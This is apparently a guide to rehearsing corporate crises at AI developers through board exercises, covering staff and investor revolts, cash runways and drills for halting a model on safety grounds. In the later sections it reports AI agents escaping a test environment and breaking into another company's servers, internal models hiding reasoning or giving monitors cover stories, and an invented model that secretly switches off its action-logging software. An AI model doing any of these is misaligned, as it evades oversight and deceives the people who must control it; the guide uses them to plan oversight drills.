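| Rival offers jobs | 24 | 1 |
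| Share sale in doubt | 25 | 1 |
| Both | 21 | 100 |
| Both, but the board explains itself well | 22 | 3 |

Neither the offer nor the doubt about the sale starts a revolt alone, but together they lead everyone to sign. A difference of one in the average threshold then determines whether three people sign or 100. Granovetter found a similar jump when he kept the average at 25 and varied the standard deviation. About six people joined when it was just below 12.2, and almost everyone joined when it was just above.

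No umpire can estimate thresholds this precisely, so it is better to calculate the result for a best guess at the average, then for averages five higher and five lower. If all three results agree, the umpire can use that result. If they disagree, the revolt could succeed or fail, and the players should try both outcomes.

Timing also matters because, in Granovetter's basic model, nobody who has joined drops out. If the board waits until Monday to reassure staff about their shares, everyone may already have signed.

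Friendships can also change the result. Granovetter gives the example of someone who will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined. Only 48 people have, but they include 15 of the person's 20 friends. If friends count double, the share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so the person joins. The staff's players should therefore choose whose names go at the top of the letter, since a popular researcher may bring in people whom a stranger would not.

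Later work suggests that large revolts are somewhat easier to forecast. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) added a little randomness, so that simulated people sometimes joined before reaching their threshold or held back after reaching it. In Granovetter's borderline case, only a quarter of revolts spread to nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds strictly. With the randomness, all of them did within 25 rounds, because someone eventually filled each gap in the sequence of thresholds. Revolts in groups of 1,000 spread to nearly everyone in about ten rounds, while those in groups of ten remained very unpredictable.

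So an umpire might be more confident about Tarn's whole staff than about its ten most senior researchers, whose departure could hurt the company more. But the umpire has to guess the spread of thresholds at Tarn, which Macy and Evtushenko knew for their simulated groups. A real board may also give in before the letter has gone through many rounds.

Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning, so the umpire should give each person a separate, higher threshold for leaving. If the share sale pays only current employees, doubt about the sale could make people more willing to sign, while the hope of saving it makes them less willing to quit before Friday. The board's players should find out which threat they face before they respond.

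### When the exercise frightens the board

An exercise can also scare directors out of a dismissal they ought to carry out. In Tarn's game, they face an angry staff, a hostile press and a company running out of money, all within five days. The harm from keeping a chief executive who hides failed safety tests might take months to appear, after the game has ended. Players may also exaggerate the revolt because revolts are fun to play.

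Some directors are already uncomfortable talking about succession, according to PwC's *The CEO succession planning practices of top-performing boards* (2026). A frightening rehearsal could make them stop discussing it altogether. If the chief executive learns that her directors have become too afraid to dismiss her, she also has less reason to tell them about the next failed test.

The organiser can counter this by playing one more turn, set four months later, in which the board never dismissed her. Tarn is about to release a new model, and the umpire rolls dice to decide whether she has hidden another failure, because making her guilty every time would push the board towards dismissal just as unfairly. If she has hidden one, the directors learn of it from a customer whom the model has harmed, and a reporter asks why they ignored the first memo. The directors can then compare the damage from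 acting with the damage from waiting.

Any director who wanted to dismiss her before the game and no longer does should write down why. If the reason is that Tarn has no second candidate for interim chief, the board can find one within days and then act. If the memo now looks unreliable, the directors should investigate it. If the reason is that the researchers would be furious, the directors have to decide how many resignations, possibly more than half of the team, they would accept to stop her from hiding another failed test.

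## Rehearsing an investor revolt

In the game about Tarn's chief executive, the main investor stays in the background until Tuesday and then sends a draft deal. Real investors can also start a crisis, usually by threatening the company's funding. Such a dispute may last months instead of days, so a game about one needs a slower clock, and its players need a good idea of how quickly each threat takes effect.

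### What investors can do, and how fast

The times below are rough guides, and a particular company's contracts may set others.

| Lever | How soon it hurts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a promised payment | The day the payment is due | Without an unmet condition, the company can sue |
| Block a share sale | Days | The investor needs a veto or a right to buy the shares first |
| Call in contract rights | Days to a month | Notice periods, and time for the company to fix the fault |
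| Sue | Days for an emergency order, months for a ruling | A judge may refuse |
| Vote out directors | A day with enough signatures, months at most listed companies | Founders' votes |
| Make a hostile bid | At least a month | Founders' votes, takeover defences, limits on selling private shares |
| Restrict computing power | Hours in principle, weeks in practice | The contract, and the supplier's own losses |

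An investor who has promised money in stages can refuse the next payment if the company has failed to meet a condition or given false information. If the investor refuses without such grounds, the company can sue, but it may run out of cash before a court rules.

The investor can also waive a condition in return for something else. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion tied to two milestones, a stock-market listing and a major AI breakthrough. OpenAI had reached neither when Amazon paid the last of the money in July, according to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Amazon reportedly agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft, which had considered suing over OpenAI's deal with Amazon. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with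 US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reported that the payment brought Amazon's stake to about 5 percent. A player whose money is conditional should also be free to waive the condition in exchange for concessions on matters it doesn't cover.

Some investors can veto the issue of new shares, which stops the company from raising money from other investors. Others can delay a sale of employees' shares, which quickly puts pressure on the board but can backfire if the staff blame the investor.

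Contract rights are easy to overlook because they are often unused until something else goes wrong. A lender may be able to demand early repayment if the company's cash falls below an agreed level, and that demand may allow a supplier to ask for payment in advance. Broadcom has several such relationships with Anthropic. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

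Lawsuits are slow, but Delaware's business court can issue an emergency order within days. It also has a quick procedure for deciding who a company's rightful directors and officers are. When Twitter sued Elon Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled the trial for October. In most games, the umpire will only have to decide whether a judge grants a temporary order.

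Investors with enough votes can sometimes replace a private company's directors in a day by written consent. At a listed company, they usually have to campaign for months before the annual meeting. They can instead make a hostile bid, which is an offer to buy the company's shares despite the board's opposition. US rules require such an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. The bidder may settle for part of the company, as Alltel did with CenturyTel.

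An investor that also supplies computing power, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023, could in theory cut off the company's supply. That would probably breach the contract, wreck the value of the supplier's own shares and frighten its other customers. The supplier is more likely to refuse extra capacity, deliver new chips late or insist on payment in advance. Seven companies bought Anthropic shares privately alongside the stock-market listing, and Zinner counts five that already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Those shares have no general vote, so the suppliers' contracts give them a more promising way to apply pressure.

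### Stability AI, 2022 to 2024

The best-documented investor revolt at an AI company was at Stability AI, a British start-up known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) reconstructs the revolt from 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents.

Two American investment firms, Coatue and Lightspeed, led a $101 million investment that closed on September 19, 2022, and valued Stability at $1 billion. The money cleared a backlog of bills from Amazon's cloud business. Sri Viswanath, a Coatue partner, joined the board. By the end of January 2023 he had told the company that it should replace its founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque.

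The investors had little success with gentler methods. They asked Mostaque to raise more money, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, but no one would invest on those terms. Mostaque disputes that there were formal valuation talks. In June *Forbes* published an article accusing him of exaggerating his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. By then Stability was running low on cash again. Lightspeed told the company's leaders that it was surprised by how little was left and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard earlier.

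Coatue gave up its board seat on October 5, 2023. A person familiar with the matter attributed this to a conflict of interest arising from a new investment by the chipmaker Intel. Lightspeed also gave up its right to observe board meetings that autumn. On October 24 Coatue wrote to Stability's leadership, demanding that Mostaque resign and that the company negotiate a sale. It also wanted to know what Mostaque, his wife and two other executives had been paid.

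Mostaque told *Fortune* that the investors had no way to remove him because he held a majority of the votes. Intel and the server maker Supermicro also invested in Stability around the end of the year, which would have weakened any attempt to cut off its funding.

Mostaque resigned late on March 22, 2024, 150 days after Coatue's letter. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that by then Stability had held early talks with several possible buyers and senior staff had kept leaving. Mostaque said other chief executives were better than him at expanding a business. It is impossible to say how much the investors contributed to his decision, but the leak of Coatue's letter made progress harder for the company. One investor thought Stability was unlikely to attract new backers even after he left.

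Coatue's experience suggests that when investors leave the board during a game, the organiser should stop giving them board papers from that turn on. They still have their shares and their grievances, but they have lost a vote and a regular source of information.

### How listed companies prepare

Listed companies have long prepared for activist shareholders, who buy a stake and then campaign for changes. A typical company watches who is buying its shares and lines up lawyers, bankers and a public relations firm. It also asks these advisers to criticise the company as an activist would. Some advisers run mock campaigns in which they play the activist.

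Many boards also keep a draft "poison pill" ready. This plan lets all other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once an attacker's stake passes a set level, often between 10 and 20 percent. Twitter's board adopted one the day after Musk made his offer public in April 2022. The board agreed to sell him the company ten days later, so the pill gave the board time but did not keep Twitter independent. Courts also limit how aggressive these plans can be. In 2021 a Delaware court struck down one at Williams, a pipeline company, that took effect at 5 percent.

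There is decent evidence that some legal defences work. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examines hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000. When shareholders could replace only part of the board each year, and there was no easy way round this, 61 percent of targets stayed independent, compared with 34 percent of the others. But shareholders of the protected companies earned less.

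The evidence for rehearsal is much weaker, because no one seems to have compared companies that practise for an activist campaign with similar ones that don't. Size and good advisers are not enough to fend off an activist. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on the company's board with the support of much larger investors. An AI developer whose founders control the votes has little use for a poison pill, but it could still benefit from asking an outsider to write the letter its angriest investor might send.

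### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026). The new shareholders can vote on three of the seven directors, but they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote unless the founders disagree with one another, according to the company's filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg. The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Until then, an activist investor's best hope is to divide the founders, so a game about Anthropic should let the player in that role approach them one at a time.

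The listing gives ordinary shareholders more power in court than in elections. They can sue over false statements in the documents used to sell the shares without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. The listing also makes it far easier for them to challenge how the directors balance profit against the public benefit. Before it, shareholders needed 2 percent of the company to bring such a case, a stake worth about $19 billion at the May valuation of $965 billion. Now they need $2 million in shares, or about 24,100 at the offer price, and several shareholders can combine their holdings to reach that amount.

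A listed company generally has four business days to report the departure of a chief executive or director, or the end of a major contract. If OpenAI had been listed in November 2023, Thanksgiving would have pushed its formal deadline for reporting Altman's dismissal to November 24, after he had already returned. In practice a listed company would announce such news at once, because stock exchanges expect it to and leaks move the share price.

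Reassuring investors privately also becomes risky. The US rule Regulation FD bars companies from giving important information to selected investors before they tell the public. Companies can tell investors who agree to keep it confidential, but those investors then cannot trade on it, so some would rather not know. If the largest shareholder phones the finance chief during a game and asks how much cash is left, the finance chief should have to choose between refusing, asking for a promise of confidentiality and telling the public. A supplier that owns shares is an awkward case because it may need the same information to decide whether to extend credit.

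During the crisis, everyone can use the share price to judge how the company is doing, though it is easy to read too much into it. Anthropic's shares fell back towards $83 on November 20 before closing at $88.91. As Zinner points out, investors were trading with each other, which did not change how much Anthropic had raised. A falling price hurts a company gradually, by making its staff poorer and its next share sale harder. In a game, the umpire can decide how far the price moves after each announcement by taking the median of several people's guesses. An announcement on Friday evening gives the board a weekend before most investors can react.

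### OpenAI's delayed listing

OpenAI remains private. It announced its confidential IPO filing in June because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December 1 the expected date was the first half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The same report says that OpenAI now wants to raise up to $20 billion in a private share sale at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion that it wanted in September.

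OpenAI gave investors until Friday, October 30, to commit, and some reduced their planned investments. It had secured about $11 billion by then, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Investors from the United Arab Emirates are leading the round alongside Coatue, the firm that tried to remove Mostaque.

This does not appear to be a revolt. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, links the cuts to a fall in AI shares, and none of these reports mentions a demand to change the management. But a finance chief faces the same shortfall whether investors are angry or just nervous. In a game, the players acting as the board could start with less investment than they expected and have to find out why.

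A listing could also temporarily ban some large investors from selling their shares. Amazon expects such a ban on its OpenAI shares, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. An unhappy investor who cannot sell has more reason to pressure the board.

### How long the money lasts

Suppose Tarn AI has survived its leadership crisis and is a much bigger company two years later. All the figures here are invented. On January 1, Tarn has $1,800 million in cash. It loses $100 million a month before computing costs, and must pay another $200 million a month under its computing contracts. Its main investor has promised to invest $1,200 million on March 1.

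The time until the cash runs out, often called the runway, is

(cash + promised payments) / (monthly loss before computing + monthly computing payments).

With the investor's money, Tarn can last

(1,800 + 1,200) / (100 + 200) = 10 months.

Without it, Tarn can last 1,800 / 300 = 6 months.

Before using this formula for a real company, the organiser should check whether its reported losses already include computing costs. They usually do, so adding the computing contracts on top could count the same bill twice. The organiser should also check when any promised payment is due, because it helps only if it arrives before the cash runs out.

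Tarn could run out of cash in less than six months because of another condition in its cloud contract. Once its cash falls to $900 million, the supplier can demand a deposit of three months of computing payments ($600 million) and hold it until the contract ends. That would leave Tarn only $1,200 million of its current $1,800 million to spend, enough for four months. With the investor's $1,200 million, Tarn would have (1,800 + 1,200 − 600) / 300 = 8 months after the same deposit. Withholding that one payment therefore cuts the runway from eight months to four, even if the supplier does not cut off any computing.

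The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. That is about $3.6 billion a month, or 12 times Tarn's monthly deficit. At that rate, the $11 billion OpenAI had secured by the end of October would cover about three months of losses. However, OpenAI has other money, including Amazon's, and an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

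Anthropic would be a poor model for this exercise. Mowshowitz reports that it had about $131 billion on hand before the listing and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, or about $1.8 billion, on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion.

### Turning the runway into a game clock

The game begins on January 1, when the main investor writes that it will not pay in March unless Tarn replaces its chief executive. The organiser tells the board's players how long each response takes. It takes three months to bring in new investors or get a court ruling, and two months to agree a sale to a larger company that would lend Tarn money in the meantime. The supplier will let Tarn halve its computing contract at two months' notice. Existing investors can arrange an emergency loan in two weeks, on their own terms.

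| Turn | Cash | Months left | What the board can still start in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. January 1 | $1,800 million | 4 | Everything |
| 2. February 1 | $1,500 million | 3 | Everything, but this is the last day to approach new investors or sue |
| 3. March 1 | $1,200 million | 2 | A sale, if talks start today, or an emergency loan |
| 4. April 1 | $900 million, then $300 million after the deposit | 1 | An emergency loan |
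| 5. April 15 | $150 million | ½ | An emergency loan, if the board accepts it today |

Halving the computing contract is the clearest example of a measure that helps less the longer the board waits. If Tarn gives notice on January 1, its computing payments fall to $100 million a month from March, and the deposit falls to $300 million. The cash then lasts until mid-July instead of May 1. If the board waits until March 1 to give notice, the saving begins on the day the money runs out. Acting early also has drawbacks, because Tarn will train its next model more slowly and may lose researchers as a result.

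The turns should get shorter as the cash runs down, perhaps from 45 minutes to 15. The board's players can see the cash figure throughout, while the investor's player has only last quarter's accounts and has to guess how desperate the board is.

The investor is also taking a risk. Suppose its existing stake is worth $3 billion under the present chief executive, $4 billion under a new one and nothing if Tarn collapses. If it withholds the payment, and p is the chance that the board gives in before Tarn collapses, the stake is worth $4p billion on average. Carrying out the threat makes sense only if that is more than $3 billion, so p has to be above 75 percent. If the investor thinks the stake is worth only $1 billion under the present chief executive, p only has to be above 25 percent.

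This leaves out a lot, including the investor's option to back down in March. But it gives the board's players a reason to find out what the investor thinks of the company. They can probably call the bluff of an investor who mainly wants a better deal, but one who has lost faith in the management is much more likely to let Tarn fail.

### When the investors are right

In another version of the game, the investor is right to be worried. Tarn has $1,500 million in cash on January 1, but the finance chief's figure is $300 million higher because he has included money that Tarn has pledged to the owner of a data centre and cannot spend. He knows this and has told only the chief executive. The person playing the investor has two sets of accounts with different cash figures and does not know which is correct, a position much like Lightspeed's at Stability.

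The usable runway is now (1,500 − 600) / 300 = 3 months, so the money runs out on April 1. When the directors decide on February 1 that they still have time to find new investors, they are already a month too late. If no director has asked to see the bank statements by March 1, the supplier demands its deposit a month earlier than the directors expect, and this reveals the missing money.

The organiser should toss a coin before the game to choose between the two versions, and tell the board's players only that both exist. An observer then notes whether a director asks the bank for the balance, and in which turn. An investor's complaint can need an answer even when it looks like a power grab. One of Mostaque's supporters among Stability's investors told *Fortune* that Coatue and Lightspeed had "tried to kick him out of his own company". The supporter may have been right about their motives,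 but Lightspeed's question about the cash still needed an answer.

In this version, the investor is right about the accounts, but the person playing the investor also has secret instructions to push for a quick, low-priced sale to another company the investor owns. The directors should correct the figures and tell the other investors. They may well have to dismiss the finance chief and the chief executive, but they can still refuse the sale.

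## Rehearsing a shutdown on safety grounds

The people who ran a safety test and the people who built the AI model may honestly disagree about what the result means. The board cannot find out whether a model is dangerous as quickly as it could check the finance chief's figures with the bank, and it may have to act before either side can prove its case.

The harm from withdrawing a model is much easier to see than the benefit. The company loses revenue within minutes and hears from angry customers the same day. If the withdrawal prevents a disaster, nobody can show afterwards that the disaster would have happened. Rivals keep selling similar models, so managers can argue, sometimes correctly, that a company acting alone will lose its market without making anyone much safer. A sudden withdrawal can also endanger people, such as patients at a hospital that uses the model to decide which of their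 messages are urgent.

A board can negotiate with an ousted chief executive or an angry investor, but it cannot change what the model can do by negotiating with the safety team.

### Who may stop a model

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has the main say over whether to train or release a model. The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026.

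| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a research job at once? | Safety, security and research staff on call | The policy's governance rules name nobody |
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| On what evidence? | Reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, reviewed by a Safety Advisory Group | A Risk Report, published every three to six months, and internal criticism of it |
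| Who can overrule them? | The board | The board, through its general powers |

OpenAI's advisers cannot block anything, because the company's leaders appoint them and can decide without them. But under commitments OpenAI made to state officials in October 2025, the board's safety committee can order a halt to a release. That committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so any exercise about OpenAI needs to include the committee's members.

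Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer and the chief executive make decisions under the policy, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of them afterwards. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes, the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The policy does not seem to explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, which an exercise could easily test.

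In frameworks published in 2025, Google DeepMind left such decisions largely to internal councils and Meta left them to senior leaders. An organiser at either company should check for a newer version.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to the company's first draft, Mowshowitz wanted four groups to have a veto over risky steps and a "big red button" for emergencies. He pointed to the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers could advise against the fatal launch but not stop it. However, giving more people the power to stop work also leads to more false alarms.

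OpenAI now has something like this button for research. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the staff on call. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In September, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) described an agent that had reached the internet from a training environment. OpenAI has since built a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. If the timings OpenAI gave in August still apply, an alert may take 30 minutes to arrive, and staff have another 30 to judge it. The system would then account for about 1 percent of the delay, so the people involved are the ones who need to rehearse.

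### When a rival changes the rules

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that passed a danger threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. An executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were still debating whether the old pledge had ever meant that Anthropic would pause alone.

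Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It does not firmly promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

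A rival's release during a game can therefore change what the company's policy requires, so the players should have the policy in front of them.

### Promises to hold drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, committed the Safety Advisory Group to "call for safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis". The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for emergencies and to test the company's response against "the pressures of our business or our culture". The exercise in this section fits that description.

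The promise lasted 16 months. The list of changes in the April 2025 version includes "Deprioritize safety drills", because OpenAI was moving to continuous red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is a valuable test of the model and its safeguards, but it cannot show whether a chief executive will withdraw a profitable product. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a plan for responding to safety incidents but does not mention practising it.

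In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. In the October 2024 version, it promised to write procedures for pausing training and for responding to a theft of model weights (the numbers that make a model work) or severe flaws in released models, and to run exercises on those procedures. Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026, and none of the eight governance measures in version 3.4 is an exercise. According to Anthropic's website, that version was still current on December 2.

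Neither company appears to have published the results of a drill held under these promises, though they may have held some privately. OpenAI described preparedness exercises to Axios in October, in a story about a public backlash, and these may partly overlap with such drills.

### Pauses and disputes in 2026

Both companies have recently had real practice at stopping work. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately paused some research. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. It told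 reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

A developer can reach a safety threshold before it has finished deciding how to respond, as OpenAI apparently did with another model, Astra. On August 7, the company concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It was still rewriting its framework that month, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, although in 2025 it had expected to update the document before it had such a model. OpenAI confirmed the rating in September and planned to release Astra with stronger safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra*.

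Anthropic announced its own pause on November 30, less than two weeks after going public. It has stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026) adds that no particular incident prompted the delay, that smaller research projects continue and that more than 100 technical staff have moved to safety work.

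In each case the company itself announced the pause, and no public fight over control followed. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a safety team wanted to stop and the chief executive did not.

Such disagreements probably exist. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

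An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic announced its pause six days later.

Mills' sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff. Her report is still a good reason to give the players who represent the staff different opinions about the danger.

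A dispute about danger can also become a dispute about who shared information with whom. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that on October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on sensitive information.

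Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In a letter to the company's oversight groups, they wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

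The public evidence is not enough to settle this dispute. OpenAI has not described the violations, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their account. But a developer can reduce the risk of a similar dispute by writing down in advance what safety staff may send to an outside evaluator and who can approve anything else within an hour.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to stop

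A developer that holds back alone can fall behind, so its chief executive may want to phone a rival and suggest that both stop. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's recent call for shared limits, which rests partly on the same concern about falling behind.

A private agreement of this kind could break US antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. Good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to restrict competitive bidding to protect public safety.

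On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't have to wait for one.

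The suit looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove an agreement. But even a weak suit costs money, and if it proceeds, the companies may have to hand over private messages.

Each company can still decide on its own to stop and announce the decision in the hope that others follow. Sharing a technical warning about a dangerous behaviour is usually much safer legally than discussing release dates. The Justice Department will review a proposed joint plan in advance, but the review takes far longer than a week and does not prevent private lawsuits.

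### From a delay to a withdrawal

*Deployment corrections* (2023) explored contingency plans for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. A developer has several options short of full withdrawal. The times below are rough estimates for a company that runs its own service.

| Step | Who must act | How long it takes | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a research job | Staff on call | Under a minute after the decision | Fully, apart from some lost work |
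| Delay a release | Chief executive | An hour | Fully, though customers may buy from a rival |
| Pause a large training run | Chief executive, head of research | Hours | Engineers restart from a saved copy, but idle machines still cost money |
| Restrict what a released model can do, or who can use it | Chief executive, product engineers | Hours to two days | Mostly |
| Move customers to an older model | Chief executive, engineers, customers | Days to weeks | Mostly, but customers must retest their own software |
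| Withdraw the model | Chief executive, perhaps the board, any cloud company that resells it | Hours, or longer through resellers | Technically yes, but some customers will not return |

The last three steps do not fully work if the developer has published the model's weights or someone has stolen them, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model.

The steps a board can take quickly are mostly the easiest to reverse, so it rarely has to choose between doing nothing and withdrawing the model. The risk is that the board takes a mild step on the first day and then treats the matter as closed.

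### Deciding beforehand what evidence is enough

Suppose Tarn AI has been selling a model called Alder for six weeks. Alder brings in $3 million a day and can work on customers' computers unattended. All details in this example are invented.

If Alder is dangerous and Tarn does nothing for a week, the harm averages $400 million. Blocking unattended work halves the harm and costs Tarn $8 million. Withdrawing Alder prevents all the harm but costs $80 million, because some customers never come back.

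Before the game, the directors estimate a 2 percent chance that a model like Alder is dangerous. Tarn's safety test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also fails 10 percent of safe ones. If Alder fails the test, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is dangerous:

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 15.5 percent.

If it also fails a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance rises to 62.3 percent. If it passes, the chance falls back to 2 percent.

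| Choice for one week | Cost if the alarm is true | Cost if it is false | Average cost at 2% | At 15.5% | At 62.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $400m | $0 | $8m | $62m | $249m |
| Block unattended work | $208m | $8m | $12m | $39m | $133m |
| Withdraw Alder | $80m | $80m | $80m | $80m | $80m |

Tarn should therefore block unattended work when the chance of danger is above 4 percent and withdraw Alder when it is above 36 percent. One failed test justifies the restriction, and two justify the withdrawal.

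The rule depends on whose losses the directors count. Suppose lawsuits would make Tarn pay only a quarter of the harm. Directors who cared only about Tarn's own money would restrict Alder only if the chance of danger were at least 16 percent. They wouldn't withdraw it even if they were certain it was dangerous, because withdrawing it would cost $72 million more than restricting it and save Tarn only $50 million more. The directors of a public benefit corporation have a legal reason to count the other three quarters of the harm.

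The starting estimate also matters. A director who began at 10 percent would reach 50 percent after one failed test and would already want to withdraw Alder. The directors should argue about the starting estimate before there is a test result to defend or attack.

A second test is also less informative if the same mistake could spoil both, or if the model can tell it is being tested. Mills' sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a cover story. If the second test catches only half of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 15.5 percent to about 9 percent, and the restriction should stay.

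### Playing the same week twice

Two groups play at the same time in separate rooms. The alarm is true in one room and false in the other, and the players know only that it could be either. If one group played both versions in turn, it would guess the second answer from the first. Tarn's real board can play in one room, and former directors and executives can play in the other.

The alarm comes from a test of 200 trials. In 6 of them, Alder switched off the software that records its actions and did not mention it. The head of product says a badly written instruction told Alder to do this. He is right in one of the two rooms, but in the other he is wrong and Alder is also switching off the recording software on customers' computers.

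The other players are the chief executive, the head of safety, three directors, the company's lawyer, two employees, the largest customer and a rival. The head of safety raised a false alarm last year. One employee helped build the test and thinks it is flawed, while the other wants to warn the public. The customer provides 15 percent of Tarn's revenue but would need three months to switch to another model. The rival has seen the same behaviour in its own model and told nobody.

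| Turn | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday morning | The safety team reports the failed test. | Whether to restrict Alder, and who may order it |
| 2. Monday afternoon | The head of product asks for a week to check the instruction. | What happens to Alder while he checks |
| 3. Monday night | A reporter has the test result from someone on the staff. | What to confirm, and whether to look for the source |
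| 4. Tuesday | The largest customer will leave if Alder is unavailable for more than 48 hours. | Whether to offer an older model, or an exception |
| 5. Wednesday | The rival releases a better model, and its chief executive phones to suggest that both companies delay their next one. | Whether to change course, and what to say on the phone |
| 6. Thursday | An outside evaluator repeats the test with a corrected instruction. | Whether to withdraw Alder, keep the restriction or lift it |

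The two rooms receive the same evidence until Thursday. Alder then switches off the recorder again in one room and leaves it on in the other.

The exception in the fourth turn is a useful trap, because if Tarn lets its largest customer keep running Alder unattended, the danger remains where Alder may do the most work. In the fifth turn, the lawyer should end any talk of release dates, but the players can still ask whether the rival has seen a model switch off its recorder.

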